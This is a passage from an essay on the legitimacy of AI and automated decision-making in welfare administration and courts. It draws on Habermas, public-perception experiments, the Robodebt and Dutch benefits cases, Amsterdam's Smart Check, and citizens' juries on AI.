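Automation can also spare people an official's prejudices. In the Dutch benefits system, parents with foreign passports were better off when no official opened their file. The system calculated most awards from the details people entered, and once a month it turned the drafts into formal decisions without anyone looking at them. The Tweede Kamer committee did not object to this. When the risk model sent an application to a member of staff instead, that person could see the applicant's nationality, and the Dutch data protection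 authority found that staff did look at it.

In Australia, too, early digitisation prevented some of the worst errors while the benefits agency was losing experienced staff. Bednarz and Zalnieriute conclude that "automation as such has not been the issue". They also describe a plan to decide who gets disability support using standard scores instead of caseworkers' evaluations. Its designers wanted to help people who could not produce a good set of recent medical reports. Critics feared that the scores would not reflect each person's particular circumstances, and the government shelved the plan in 2021. Discretion lets an official notice an unusual case, but it also favours applicants who know how to present themselves. In *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State*, Ranchordás (2024) warns that a general return to individual discretion would conflict with consistency and the rule of law.

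Letting programs approve claims while leaving refusals to people would protect many claimants, but an automatic approval can still harm them if it is later reversed. The Dutch authorities paid benefits in advance and checked entitlement later, and families had often spent the money by the time the authorities asked for it back. People who receive money automatically also need to know whether they can keep it.

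### Is the line between system and lifeworld too sharp?

Critics have long complained that Habermas makes the lifeworld look too innocent and the system too uniform. The philosopher Nancy Fraser pointed out in the 1980s that money and power also govern family life. The claimant's partner, for example, controlled her through a joint bank account. A state payment gives her a way out of domination at home, and describing administration as an invasion of the lifeworld leaves this out.

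Murphy raises the opposite difficulty, about the system. Teachers, nurses and caseworkers use their judgment every day, and so partly make the policies they carry out. Habermas paid little attention to them, and Murphy concludes that Habermas's two-level picture of society works only in certain situations. Applying that picture to Robodebt is also puzzling. If a benefits office belongs to the system by definition, money and power already govern it, and it is hard to see what they could be colonising. The damage did reach people's homes, where they had to live with debts and the shame of an accusation, but pointing to these effects does not explain what was wrong with how the office made its decisions.

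Murphy argues that communicative reason can also be taken too far. He tentatively suggests that the demand for transparency in public services may have become excessive and caused its own harm. It would be unbearable, for example, if a department made every claimant discuss the fraud rule before paying her.

A more modest form of the thesis survives these objections without dividing society into two regions. For any decision, one can ask whether the person's objection could change it, and whether enough such objections could change the rule. Robodebt's recipients sometimes got their own decisions changed, but for years they could not change the rule. Many Dutch parents could change neither, because nobody would tell them what they had to answer. Most people in SyRI's register did not know there was anything to object to. An office with paper files and a stubborn clerk could fail in the same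 ways, and an automated office could avoid these failures if claimants who disagreed could reach someone with the authority to reopen their cases and report faults in the rule.

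## Does public acceptance show that AI in courts is legitimate?

Most of the people whose records SyRI processed never complained, because they did not know about it. Their silence was public acceptance only in a thin sense, since nobody had given them reasons for the system that they could accept or reject.

People may accept AI in courts out of habit as well as ignorance. Defendants who have only ever seen judges consult a risk score may regard it as part of what courts do. People can also reject something they have good reason to want. For example, litigants might object to a program that makes half as many mistakes in court transcripts as human typists do, because the word "AI" makes them think of a robot judge. People may also find a model unacceptable as a judge even though it treats like cases alike, which some researchers call the "consistency-acceptability divergence".

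Acceptance and acceptability can therefore come apart in both directions. For many social scientists, though, legitimacy is a matter of what people believe.

### Legitimacy as belief

The German sociologist Max Weber thought that modern government depends on people's belief that rule-bound institutions are entitled to give orders. For example, a driver pays a fine because a court with the authority to impose it has done so, even if she doesn't admire the judge.

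The British political theorist David Beetham judged legitimacy by whether power follows rules, whether those rules can be justified, and whether people consent. The second criterion brings him closer to Habermas. But Beetham's justification appeals to beliefs that a society already shares, so a widespread prejudice could help justify an unjust rule.

The American psychologist Tom Tyler studied where such beliefs come from. He argues that people obey authorities largely because they regard them and their procedures as proper, not only because they like the results. People are more willing to accept an unfavourable decision if they could give their side, if the official seemed neutral and respectful, and if someone explained the outcome. Researchers call this procedural justice.

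Tyler's list resembles what Habermas's theory requires of a judgment, but it explains why people see a process as fair, not what makes a judgment legitimate. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, recount evidence that people may find a process fairer when they have had a chance to speak, even if what they said had little influence on the outcome, provided they felt heard. For Habermas, a hearing that could not have changed the decision would be a pretence, however satisfied the litigant was. Tyler's tradition does not deny this, since its researchers, as Chen and colleagues point out, describe how people experience fairness and do not judge whether they are right.

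### Abiri's three principles

The legal scholar Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, applies this tradition to AI. He treats legitimacy as recognition, meaning a widespread belief among those subject to power that it is exercised rightfully. Good performance does not guarantee it. Social media companies gave people far more opportunity to publish and organise, and still faced a crisis over why a few firms should set the rules for speech. Abiri thinks the law cannot create recognition by decree but can make it more likely, and he proposes three principles:

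- Integration: institutions that people already regard as entitled to make rules, such as legislatures and agencies, should set the rules for AI, so that everyone can see who wrote them.
- Familiarity: officials should publish the rules and their reasons in plain language, in forms that people in that country know and trust, and keep a record of changes.
- Contestation: anyone affected should be able to get an impartial second look by a published deadline, with an explanation and a remedy that repairs the mistake.

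For the fraud model, this would mean that parliament or an openly made regulation set the threshold, the department published it, and a claimant could have a refusal reviewed promptly. Habermas would want much the same, and Abiri cites him in support of integration.

Habermas's account differs from the view that legitimacy is recognition when recognition is easier to obtain. Abiri reports research by Fu, Xu and Zhang in China, which found that legality without guaranteed rights or independent courts still made policies, including online censorship, seem more legitimate to respondents. Signs of fair procedure had a larger effect. If legitimacy is recognition, legal form made the censorship somewhat more legitimate, whereas Habermas would say it only made people think so. Abiri warns that legitimacy built on form alone is fragile, especially in democracies, and that organisations can stage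 procedures that change very little. But the warning about fragility is a prediction about how long a belief will last, so it gives no grounds for criticising a belief that does last.

Integrating AI models into courts carries a particular risk. People already accept the authority of courts, so they may extend it to a model that a court uses before anyone has examined the model.

### Rating a judge who uses AI

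Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, asked 1,800 people in the United States to read about a judge's decision, half about bail and half about sentencing. Each half contained roughly equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White participants. The judge relied on expertise alone, on expertise and an AI tool, or on the tool alone. These judges scored 3.32, 3.24 and 3.14 respectively on a legitimacy scale from 1 to 5. The differences were statistically significant but small.

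Participants also picked words to describe what they had read. The researchers added a point for each positive word, such as "honesty", and subtracted one for each negative word, such as "biased". The average scores were 7.20, 5.59 and 1.41. Replacing expertise with AI lowered the legitimacy score by about 0.4 standard deviations and the word score by about 1.2, where a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary.

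The wording of the legitimacy scale may explain much of this contrast. One item was about the judge in the story, while six others were about judges in general, for example whether they are "fair and impartial". A paragraph about one fictional judge is unlikely to change someone's opinion of the whole profession, so the small effect may mean only that people kept their existing opinions of judges.

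Black participants gave higher legitimacy ratings than the other two groups, which Fine and colleagues interpret as greater openness to AI. But Black participants rated judges higher overall, and the effect of AI on legitimacy did not differ significantly between the groups, so the result provides little evidence about how they regard AI.

People who thought that judges trusted AI tools also tended to trust the tools more. They may have been projecting their own view onto judges or deferring to them. In *Algocracy in the Judiciary*, Flórez Rojas (2025) distinguishes trust, the willingness to be vulnerable to an institution, from trustworthiness, the institution's capacity to deserve that trust. She notes that people who cannot understand or challenge a system often have to rely on trust. If they trust it because judges do, their trust is only as well founded as the judges'. The judge who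 sentenced Loomis could not find out how COMPAS weighed the defendant's answers, so people who trusted the score because the judge did would have been no better informed.

### A hearing before an algorithm

Chen and colleagues tested whether a better procedure could make an algorithm seem as fair as a human judge. For their first experiment, in 2020, they had 1,710 Americans read about a man who lost his case. An arbitrator refused him a refund on a $2,500 camera, or a court denied him bail or gave him the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether there was a hearing, and whether people could understand how the decision was reached. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and their ratings averaged 0.47 points lower for the algorithm than for the human.

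The second experiment used only the bail case, with 5,086 people, and the gap was 0.58. A hearing raised ratings by 0.287 and an intelligible decision by 0.295, with no significant difference between human and algorithm. Let *b* be the average rating of a human judge who offers neither. An algorithm that offers both would then score about

*b* − 0.578 + 0.287 + 0.295 = *b* + 0.004,

which closes the gap. But a human judge who also offered both would score about *b* + 0.58, and the gap would reopen. The procedure can therefore make up for the algorithm only where the human court provides less. Many courts do decide minor matters on paper, so the comparison is not absurd, though those courts could also improve by adding a human hearing.

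Chen and colleagues then estimated why people rated the algorithm lower. Doubts about its accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap and doubts about its thoroughness for 27%, whereas the sense that John had no voice accounted for only 2%. These estimates depend on strong statistical assumptions that nobody can verify. If they are roughly right, they should encourage supporters of AI in courts, because a doubt about accuracy is a dispute about truth, which evidence can settle. The participants had read that both decision-makers were very accurate, but some may have doubted this of the algorithm, which would have been reasonable because they were given no evidence for it.

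The explanations in the experiment had a similar limitation. Participants read that John could work out how much each factor mattered, but they did not see him do it. They also read that a hearing had taken place, but not what he said. They were rating the announcement of a hearing and of an explanation, so they could not tell if either was bad. Henning and Langenbach find in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer, but a well-written explanation that misstates why the claimant was refused might have the same effect on her.

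### A human who barely looks

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, added a third kind of decision-maker, a human who consults an algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. Across two experiments, 7,651 people assessed sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. According to a seminar announcement from NJB, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, each person assessed only one arrangement, and the human's review was thorough in some versions and brief in others.

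Adding a human eliminated the fairness gap, even when the human did very little. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that people rated decisions by AI alone as less fair than human decisions, but rated those that combined a human with AI about as fair as human ones.

Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight legitimises a flawed algorithmic process. The claimant has good reason to care how carefully a judge reviews her case, because a hurried judge could easily miss the lines about her violent partner. Yet participants were satisfied with the brief review too, which is the best evidence so far that acceptance does not depend on good reasons. They need not have been careless, since someone who sees only one version has nothing to compare it with, but a court cannot use their approval to judge whether its reviews are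 good enough.

The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Black liberals may expect less protection from a human reviewer, though this would need testing. Someone who wanted to know whether the procedure was acceptable would start by asking them what was wrong with it, while someone interested only in recognition might see them as the people still to be won over.

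### Budgets and wind turbines

Two German experiments dealt with political decisions rather than court judgments. They distinguished input legitimacy (whether citizens can influence a decision), throughput legitimacy (whether the process is fair) and output legitimacy (whether the results are good).

In *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, Starke and Lünich surveyed a non-representative sample of 572 volunteers in April 2019. Participants read that the EU's annual budget had been divided up by politicians, by an AI system, or by politicians acting on an AI system's suggestions. The researchers report differences as an effect size *r*, where 0 means no difference and 0.1 is conventionally small. Participants rated AI alone below politicians alone on every measure: citizens' influence (0.25), the process (0.15), whether the budget would meet its goals (0.11), and acceptance of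 the decision (0.15). They rated politicians who used AI suggestions below politicians alone on citizens' influence (0.13), but just as highly on the other measures.

All participants saw the same chart of the same budget, but they expected less from it when a machine had chosen the figures. Starke and Lünich conclude that factual legitimacy, by which they roughly mean the quality of policies and their outcomes, does not necessarily correspond to perceived legitimacy. Their notion of factual legitimacy is narrower than rational acceptability, unless good outcomes are enough to make power rightful, which is a separate dispute.

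*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026), a later study from the same group, reports a survey of 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022 about sites for wind turbines. In one version, an AI system proposed the sites, using data that included local acceptance of turbines. In the other, a citizens' council made the first selection. A regional authority had to approve the sites in both versions. The council scored 0.23 higher on the five-point scale for citizens' influence (a standardised effect of 0.12), and the researchers detected no other difference. Presenting the energy shortage as a threat to national security did not change this.

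Lünich and colleagues stress that the comparison does not isolate the effect of AI, because only one version had a council. In a council, residents can object to a site and hear a reply, while the AI system works with data about them. That difference matters greatly in Habermas's theory, but participants' ratings of the two versions differed by less than a quarter of a point.

Participants' opinion of wind power was a much stronger predictor of whether they found the process fair (standardised coefficient 0.41) than who had selected the sites (0.02). Some participants may have called a process fair because they liked what it would produce. Opinion also depends on how researchers ask, so a government could quote whichever survey result suited it. In another German survey, only about 15% favoured using AI in political decisions, yet participants in the wind power study rated an AI-supported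 decision almost as highly as one that began with a council.

### What the ratings measure

Most of these people reacted to a short text about a hypothetical decision that did not affect them. They could not ask questions, or raise an objection and hear the answer. People's reactions also vary with the task. *Algorithms in the court* notes this in its review of earlier findings, which are rather mixed.

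Surveying people with experience of courts would remove some of these limits. *Judging AI* surveyed 317 American judges about adopting AI, but the judges would be using it, and litigants would have to live with the results. Appeal rates, like those in the Pakistani experiment, show what real litigants did, but a losing party may decide not to appeal only because it can't afford to.

Surveying litigants would be a clear improvement. A real John Smith would know what he had told the court and could notice that the transcript left it out. He would also know that he had lost, and might call any procedure unfair for that reason. Even a perfect survey of litigants would still measure social acceptance, though among better-informed people.

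### Approval after informed argument

A measure closer to Habermas's idea would record what people think after they have argued about a system and could have stopped it. For the department's fraud model, it might work like this:

1. Organisers draw participants by lot from the people the model affects, much as for a citizens' jury, and reserve places for honest claimants whose payments it delayed.
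2. Each participant says privately whether the department should keep the model, and why.
3. Participants receive the error rates, the comparison of harms behind the threshold, and the cost of managing without the model. The department and its critics each write part of this material, and participants can demand more.
4. They argue for two days, and the department has to answer their objections.
5. They vote in secret to keep, change or scrap the model. The department has promised beforehand to suspend it if they reject it.

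People may approve of something only because they expect it to go ahead anyway, so the promise matters. Drawing on the political scientist James Fishkin, Abiri suggests that people who have time and materials to learn may become more willing to accept hard trade-offs. An agency might therefore hold such a meeting simply to win people over, but doing so would be riskier if the participants could switch off its model.

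High approval could still be the work of a charming official. To find out whether argument makes people more discerning, the organisers could first try the method on fictional systems. Half the groups would discuss a model whose recommendations an agent checks against the file. The other half would discuss the same model with an agent who approves each recommendation in ten seconds. If *A*ₛ is the share who approve of the sound version and *A*_f the share who approve of the flawed one, then

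*D* = *A*ₛ − *A*_f

measures how far approval depends on the quality of the review. Suppose 70% approve of the sound version and 68% of the flawed one before the discussion, so that *D* is 2 percentage points. Afterwards the figures are 64% and 31%, and *D* is 33 points. The sound system has become less popular, but its 64% is better evidence than the original 70%, because many of the people who approved would have rejected a system with a serious fault. If *D* had stayed at 2 points, even 90% approval would have meant little.

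One could object that the organisers have already decided what counts as a fault, which the participants are supposed to work out. The organisers can limit this problem by choosing faults that the department would admit. The trial then tests whether the method catches obvious defects before anyone relies on it for disputed choices, such as the threshold. A trial with fictional systems cannot show how people behave when rejection has consequences, because nothing depends on the vote.

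The final vote could also be wrong. Someone who was absent might have had an objection that nobody thought of, and a confident speaker can sway the participants. The organisers should therefore publish the objections and replies along with the result, so that outsiders can judge the replies. The whole process would be far too expensive for every piece of software a court buys, but not for a model that will score a million people.

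### What low ratings are good for

Perceived legitimacy still matters under Habermas's theory, because threats alone do not secure compliance. A fair court that people wrongly distrust may need to explain itself better or let outsiders check its claims.

Low ratings are also useful for finding objections. One participant in the study by Fine and colleagues wrote that "AI does not allow for decisions based on mitigating or aggravating circumstances". A court could test this claim by giving the tool pairs of cases that differ only in such a circumstance. If the participant is right, the tool fails to do what Günther thinks judges are for, and the objection is a good one however many people share it. Abiri similarly treats resistance as a sign that people lack reasons they can follow or a way to challenge decisions. High ratings are less informative because people can give them without having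 thought of any objection.

Lawmakers can also use the ratings to see where public opinion will not protect litigants. If people are content with any human reviewer, courts will face little pressure to keep reviews thorough as caseloads grow. Parliament would have to apply that pressure itself, for instance by making courts publish how long reviewers spend on a case and how often they depart from the recommendation.

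## Who must take part in decisions about public AI?

Parliament can make departments and courts publish figures on how carefully staff check an AI system's results, but somebody then has to debate those figures. Habermas's discourse principle refers to everyone possibly affected. For a model used to detect benefit fraud, that group is large, and its members stand to lose quite different things.

### A choice between two thresholds

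Suppose that 100,000 people claim an advance in a year and that 1,000 of the claims are fraudulent. The department can flag every claim above a fairly low risk score, flag only those with the highest scores, or check nobody.

| | Lower threshold | Stricter threshold | No checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 800 | 500 | 0 |
| Frauds missed | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 4,950 | 990 | 0 |
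| Share of flagged claims that are fraudulent | 14% | 34% | – |
| Share of all claims classified correctly | 94.85% | 98.51% | 99% |

If the department only wanted to be right as often as possible, it would check nobody, because 99% of claims are honest. A missed fraud and a wrongly flagged claimant each count as one mistake in a measure of accuracy, but people would disagree about how serious one is compared with the other.

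The lower threshold catches 300 more frauds than the stricter one but delays payment to 3,960 more honest people, or about 13 for each additional fraud caught. It therefore does less harm only if paying a fraudulent claim is more than 13 times as bad as delaying an honest one. Universal Credit advances averaged about £570 in 2024–25. At that average, catching the 300 frauds would save about £171,000, or £43 for each additional honest person delayed, before the cost of reviewing 4,260 more files. Many people would accept an hour's delay to save taxpayers £43, but far fewer would accept a fortnight without rent money.

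### Everyone possibly affected

The word "possibly" matters because the department sets the threshold before anyone knows whom the model will flag. On average, the lower threshold holds up 5% of honest claimants and the stricter one 1%, but the risk is probably not spread evenly. Suppose that 2,000 of the honest claimants have just opened a bank account, and that the lower threshold flags half of them. Their risk is 50%, while everyone else's is about 4%. A claimant with an old account could sensibly accept the lower threshold for herself, but not on behalf of the woman who has just left her partner and opened a new account.

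Caseworkers would have to review 5,750 files instead of 1,490, and about six in every seven would belong to honest people. Taxpayers might object to the stricter threshold because lax checks attract more fraud, which would push the number of dishonest claimants above 1,000. Dishonest claimants are also affected, and although others could not accept their wish to escape detection as a reason, someone who lied about one payslip could reasonably object to losing all support for a year. The table also leaves out people who need an advance but never apply because they are afraid of an investigation.

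It is hard to say where the list of affected people should end, since a claimant's landlord is also affected when the rent is late. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle of including everyone affected, taken literally, would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. Nancy Fraser later preferred to ask who is subject to an institution's rules, which would include the claimant but not her landlord. That seems the better test for deciding who gets a vote. Consulting more people to find objections does little harm, though, because the landlord can report how soon tenants fall into arrears without having a say in the result.

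Fraser's test also includes people who cannot vote. Habermas's democratic principle refers to the assent of citizens, but many people who claim benefits are not citizens of the country that pays them. In the Dutch childcare scandal, the model gave applicants who were not citizens higher risk scores. They could not vote for the parliament that passed the rules, so a department that relies on parliament alone will not hear from people like them.

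Nobody can assemble 100,000 claimants, so a smaller group has to raise objections on their behalf. A group chosen purely by lot can easily leave out the people with the most to say. If the department drew 18 claimants at random, the chance that none of them had been wrongly flagged would be about 40% under the lower threshold (0.9505¹⁸) and 84% under the stricter one. The fewer people a system harms, the more likely a random draw is to leave them out, which is a good reason to reserve places for them.

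### Authorising, designing, reviewing and contesting

People can take part in authorising a system (whether the department should use a fraud model at all, and for what), designing it (which data, which threshold, how long a review may take), reviewing it once it is running, and contesting what it does to them. Contesting is the most familiar form of participation and the easiest to grant as a right, but the rule behind Robodebt stayed in use despite numerous successful appeals.

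*The legitimacy gap*, an article by the political scientists Pascal König and Georg Wenzelburger, gives a reason for involving the public in design in particular. According to Prien's summary, *New article on the legitimacy gap of algorithmic decision-making*, officials who use such systems can obtain certain outcomes by changing the parameters beforehand, so the traditional basis of administrative legitimacy no longer suffices. An overly suspicious caseworker affects the people whose files reach her desk, but someone who moves the threshold in the table changes what happens to 3,960 honest people at once, without looking at any of them. König and Wenzelburger propose that stakeholders take part in both adopting and designing a system, with support from a critical civil society, journalists and a public that knows something about algorithms.

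Their proposal leaves open who counts as a stakeholder when interests conflict. But it does separate adoption from design, which agencies that consult people often conflate.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers had been selecting the applications, and more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

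City staff presented the plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected to treating year of birth as a sign of fraud and to using algorithms on citizens' data without democratic control. It also thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

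The city dropped age and some other variables and continued. In effect, it had asked for advice on design, received an answer about authorisation, and used only the parts about design.

The first version of the model, tested in May 2022, was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team corrected this by giving some past cases more weight. During the 2023 pilot, on nearly 1,600 real applications, the model was biased in the opposite direction, this time against Dutch nationals and women. openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people, but the journalists, who obtained data from the city, found that it flagged more applicants and was no better than caseworkers at identifying those worth investigating.

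Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. The Participation Council, which no longer exists, had given much the same reason twenty months earlier. Members of the elected city council had learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to start, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, complained that they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

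Defenders of Smart Check can point out that the city went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old system discriminated and said the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and with constant demands for paperwork. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied, a proposal that is already excluded when the discussion begins with a fraud model.

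### What citizens' juries have decided

The Participation Council consisted of people with a direct stake. A mini-public is a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who learn about an issue and deliberate on it. In 2019, researchers held mini-publics on AI in two UK cities, Manchester and Coventry. According to van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, 451 people applied, and most of those selected had applied through a job website. The organisers picked 18 people for each city to match England's population in age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and, as far as possible, views on automation. Each participant received £500 for five days, plus £25 for expenses.

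The jurors chose between an AI system that explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert, one that matched the expert and explained its decisions partly, and one that beat the expert and explained nothing. Of the 36 jurors, 31 chose the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes and 33 chose it for matching donated kidneys to patients. Only nine chose it for recruiting staff, and only eight for a criminal justice decision, while 15 preferred the full explanation. One group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came out. For recruitment and criminal justice, jurors thought an explanation could help people improve their prospects and help humans find bias.

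The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, was drawing up guidance on explaining AI decisions and reported on the juries in June 2019 (ICO, 2019). According to HeRC, a health research centre in Manchester, the juries' findings fed into the guidance, and jurors met policymakers to discuss them. But the organisers had chosen the accuracy figures to produce clear choices, and the ballot offered three automated systems and no option to do without one, so the jurors took part only in decisions about design.

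Later groups have considered broader questions but had less influence. In Ireland, a jury of 24 met from September to December 2024 and made 25 recommendations on AI in healthcare, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). RTÉ's *Call for independent regulator of AI's role in healthcare* reports that the jury then had to write to two ministers to ask for an independent regulator.

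In Cambridgeshire, 95 residents spent five days in November 2025 discussing fictional uses of AI by councils, and 29 of them then met in person. According to the interim results in ai@cam's *Public dialogue on AI in local government*, participants wanted a named person to be responsible for every use of AI, exit plans in case a system failed, and a role for service users from setting the first principles through to monitoring. They did not want AI to make decisions that directly affect people's lives. ai@cam, a University of Cambridge programme, commissioned the dialogue mainly to guide research, so the results did not oblige any council to act.

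Courts are further behind in involving the public. The Legal Services Board's *AI in Legal Services* (2026) used deliberative workshops, but they covered legal services, not judges. It found strong support for AI's potential to improve access to justice and firm expectations of consumer protection. Sargeant's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026) reviewed the British evidence and found no study of how AI affected people when it helped to sort, advise on or decide their own legal problems. Most research on public attitudes used surveys and hypothetical cases. In one such study, by Tomlinson and colleagues, 57.9% of participants agreed that an ordinary tribunal process ensured fairness, but only 21.7% agreed when AI summarised the case papers.

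Researchers at King's College London are building a prototype for minor criminal cases that magistrates handle through the Single Justice Procedure. King's Digital Lab's *Algorithmic Justice, Beyond Binary* describes the prototype, in which a model reads the defendant's statement and marks any significant circumstances. The researchers plan to use it in workshops. A defendant could then point to a sentence about a violent partner that the model had missed, which would be harder with only a general description of AI to discuss.

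In a speech on AI and justice, the British judge Briggs (2026) called one question on the subject a matter for the people, "and for taxpayers in particular", rather than for lawyers. Singling out taxpayers is odd because, although they pay for the courts, litigants may lose their homes there.

### Does the public want to be involved?

One could object that most people don't care about taking part. König, Wenzelburger and two colleagues tested this with more than 3,000 Germans in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement*. Each participant made ten choices, each time picking one of two algorithms or neither for predicting burglaries or skin cancer. The algorithms differed in cost, transparency, how many burglaries or cancers they caught, and whether the people concerned had no role, gave opinions or gave consent.

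Participants cared most about catching more cases. In the first study, they preferred an algorithm that predicted 10% of burglaries, at €6 per household a year, to having none, even with no transparency and no involvement of the people concerned. They valued letting the police see how the algorithm worked about as much as predicting another 4.5% of burglaries. They also valued involvement, but whether the people concerned could only comment or had to consent made no clear difference.

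The researchers kept the task simple by describing effectiveness only as the share of cases caught. They did not say how many innocent people the police would watch or how many healthy patients would have unnecessary tests. Someone shown the two thresholds for benefit fraud this way would compare 80% with 50% and never learn about the 3,960 additional honest claimants. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people won't demand a say when they see only the benefits, but it doesn't show what they would want after seeing the whole table, or after the model had flagged them.

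### Who explains the system to everyone else?

Alexander Buhmann and Christian Fieseler, who work on business communication and ethics in Norway, start from the problem that people cannot argue about a system they do not understand. In *Towards a deliberative framework for responsible innovation in artificial intelligence*, they propose principles of discourse meant to offset this opacity, and consider how developers, the organisations that use AI and civil society depend on one another. According to a summary from BI Norwegian Business School, developers should disclose their technology's shortcomings, and journalists and activists should translate between the experts who can inspect a system and the public it may affect.

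In *Deep Learning Meets Deep Democracy*, Buhmann and Fieseler distinguish several reasons why a system may be opaque, each of which calls for a different response. If an agency keeps a simple model secret, as the Dutch State did with SyRI, it can publish the model. If experts can follow a model but claimants can't, somebody has to explain it to them. If even a model's developers can't fully trace what it does, people can judge it only by watching its results over time. Buhmann and Fieseler therefore want deliberation in several venues, some for experts and some for laypeople, with AI companies helping both groups reach informed judgments.

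The weakness is that a company has little reason to help people object to its product. Buhmann and Fieseler are aware of this and call the industry's role as gatekeeper ambivalent. Rather than rely on corporate responsibility, a public agency can simply refuse to buy from a company that will not disclose how its model works.

Amsterdam's Smart Check supports their point about journalists. The city gave several versions of the model and data on real applicants to reporters, who found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city confirmed that it had not looked at whether applicants had children. But the reporters published this in June 2025, more than a year after the city abandoned the model. If they had received the same material in 2022, the Participation Council could have used their findings.

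### Whose way of arguing counts?

Including the right people may not be enough. The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in the 1990s that deliberation tends to favor speech that is calm, general and well ordered, a style that educated and privileged people learn early, so others can speak without being taken seriously. She wanted greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to count alongside formal argument.

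A remark by Paul de Koning, who managed the Smart Check pilot, illustrates what Young had in mind. He doubted that the Participation Council would ever have supported the project, because there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system. Its members may well have been angry, but they had also given reasons about age discrimination, privacy and democratic control, and anger does not weaken those reasons.

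Habermas can reply that his rules of argument explicitly allow people to express attitudes, desires and needs. A story can also contain a reason. "I opened the account because I had left him" is both autobiography and evidence that the model misclassifies new accounts. Other participants still have to ask how common her situation is, as they would with a vivid story about a fraudster. So Young's objection is more a warning that discussion chairs will apply the rules unfairly without noticing than a refutation of the rules.

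A jury in Brussels shows how hard it is to act on this warning. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes how about 20 residents discussed an imaginary AI system that would ration electricity during shortages. The organisers asked them to write short stories about the future and illustrated these with an image generator. Pop Stefanija and Heyman still concluded that the format had discouraged other ways of knowing and had narrowed the problem. One method, guidance ethics, does not let participants ask whether the technology should be used at all. The jury met for three eight-hour sessions, which would be difficult for a single parent, and many participants dropped out even though the organisers paid them and held the sessions at weekends.

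Fraser went further than Young by arguing in 1990 that people of unequal status cannot talk as equals by agreeing to ignore the inequality, because ignoring it usually helps those of higher status. She argued that subordinate groups also need discussions of their own, which she called subaltern counterpublics, where they can work out what they need and how to express it before they join the wider debate. Van der Vliet had helped found such a group, Women on Welfare, in the late 1970s. Habermas later conceded that his early history of the public sphere had neglected such rival publics.

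For a fraud model, this means paying claimants' groups to meet first, with an expert they have chosen. Critics worry that separate groups will become more fixed in their views or speak only for their most active members. Fraser answered that such groups also try to persuade the wider public, so they must give reasons that outsiders can assess. For example, a claimants' group that wanted no fraud checks would still have to answer taxpayers' objections.

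### Should other citizens defer to a jury?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont, who works in Habermas's tradition, objects to letting mini-publics make decisions. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she points out that participants may resemble the population when they arrive, but then they hear evidence and change their minds, as they are meant to. Other citizens have not heard that evidence. If the government tells them to accept the verdict because people like them reached it, they have to defer blindly, since they can neither control the participants nor tell whether they would have agreed with them.

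The results of the 2019 juries partly support her argument. Both juries heard the same presentations and used the same materials. On recruitment, the Manchester jurors split equally between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle one. A citizen who had promised to follow the jury would have had a clear choice to follow in Coventry but not in Manchester.

Citizens also defer to parliaments, which rarely share all their views. But they can vote a parliament out, and a jury goes home. The difficulty would remain with a permanent body such as the standing citizens' assembly on AI recommended to the UK government in Data-Driven Innovation's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, because random selection does not make its members answerable to voters either. Lafont would rather have mini-publics start wider debates, by contesting majority opinion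 or by warning the public about an issue it has overlooked. The Coventry jurors' reasons could be useful to someone who rejects their verdict. (How many people would have to agree in the end is another matter.)

### Consultation as decoration

Limiting a jury to advice creates the opposite danger, because officials can ignore the advice and still advertise that they asked for it. They can also choose a question that has no inconvenient answer. Publishing a reply makes the advice a little harder to ignore, although a developer can reply politely without changing anything. Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025), which assesses a UK government tool called Consult, includes the public's views, recommendations and a response from the developer.

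A jury or a claimants' council could instead have the power to pause a system until elected representatives had debated the body's objections and voted. Officials could not ignore its judgment, but other citizens would not have to defer to it, since representatives they could vote out would make the final decision. A body that objected to everything could delay useful systems, so the law would need to set a deadline for the vote. If Amsterdam's Participation Council had held this power in March 2022, the elected city council would have had to vote on Smart Check about a year before the pilot, instead of learning about it in the month the pilot was due to start.

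## How much agreement is needed?

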